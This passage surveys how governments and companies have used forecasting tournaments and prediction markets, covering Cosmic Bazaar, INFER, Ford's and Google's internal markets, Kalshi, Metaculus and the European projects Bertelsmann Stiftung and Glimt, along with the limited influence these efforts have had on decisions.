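*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) found that most officials preferred percentages to phrases. In US intelligence reports, "likely" can officially mean anything from 55% to 80%. One policymaker asked for percentages rounded to the nearest 5 to avoid exaggerating their precision.

They also wanted forecasts to come with the reasons behind them, including the evidence against them, and to appear in documents they already read, such as the president's daily briefing. Ciocca and colleagues recommend letting policymakers submit questions and having editors clarify the wording. Several of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought the most important thing was a senior official who would ask for and fund the forecasts. About 60% supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement,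 though others expected analysts to treat this as a formality.

### Cosmic Bazaar, RAND and Google

Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, which opened in 2020, was a forecasting tournament for government staff. By April 2021, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. Ciocca and colleagues proposed it as a possible model for the United States, but they report how many people took part, not whether the forecasts changed any decision. Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that the tournament has since ended and may restart at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. Ingber's source is Adam Siegel, whose company, Cultivate Labs, makes forecasting software for governments.

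Cultivate Labs also worked with the University of Maryland on INFER, a public forecasting site that opened in February 2022 to inform US officials about AI, biotechnology and other technologies. INFER later moved to the think tank RAND and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

Companies have a different problem, because a useful forecast can reveal their plans. Ford once ran conditional markets on whether customers would like possible new car features. Bets were to count only if Ford tested the feature. Every trader would have learned from the payouts which features Ford had tested and how well they did, so the company stopped settling the markets on the real results.

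Google opened an internal prediction market in 2005 and filled it with entertaining questions to attract employees. The founder of FutureSearch did the same with Google's current market, which he created in 2020. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), he writes that even the large public markets now have few serious users. He found 2,821 questions on Kalshi and Polymarket about risks such as wars and bank failures, with $3.8 billion in trading. News organizations cite the market prices, and he thinks energy traders and shipping companies benefited from them during the 2026 Iran war. But he has never seen a market be the original source of a news story, because a subject has to be in the news before it attracts enough traders.

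Kalshi's weekly questions on COVID-19 in 2021 were what many experts had asked for, but they averaged $8,000 in trading, and no hospital system or health agency seems to have used them. Asterisk also reports that Metaculus's forecasts, including its conditional ones, have had little effect on institutions. This assessment comes from a founder who now sells AI forecasts, so he has a reason to find the alternatives disappointing, but he used to be Metaculus's chief technology officer and would probably have known of major successes.

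Two European projects base their forecasting questions on what officials want to know. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung holds workshops where officials discuss a strategic problem, such as NATO's eastern border, and choose signs to watch for, which become forecasting questions. On Sweden's Glimt, the public answers questions from Ukrainian officials. Siegel told Ingber that some of the results go into Ukraine's intelligence analysis, and that Russia is almost certainly trying to corrupt them.
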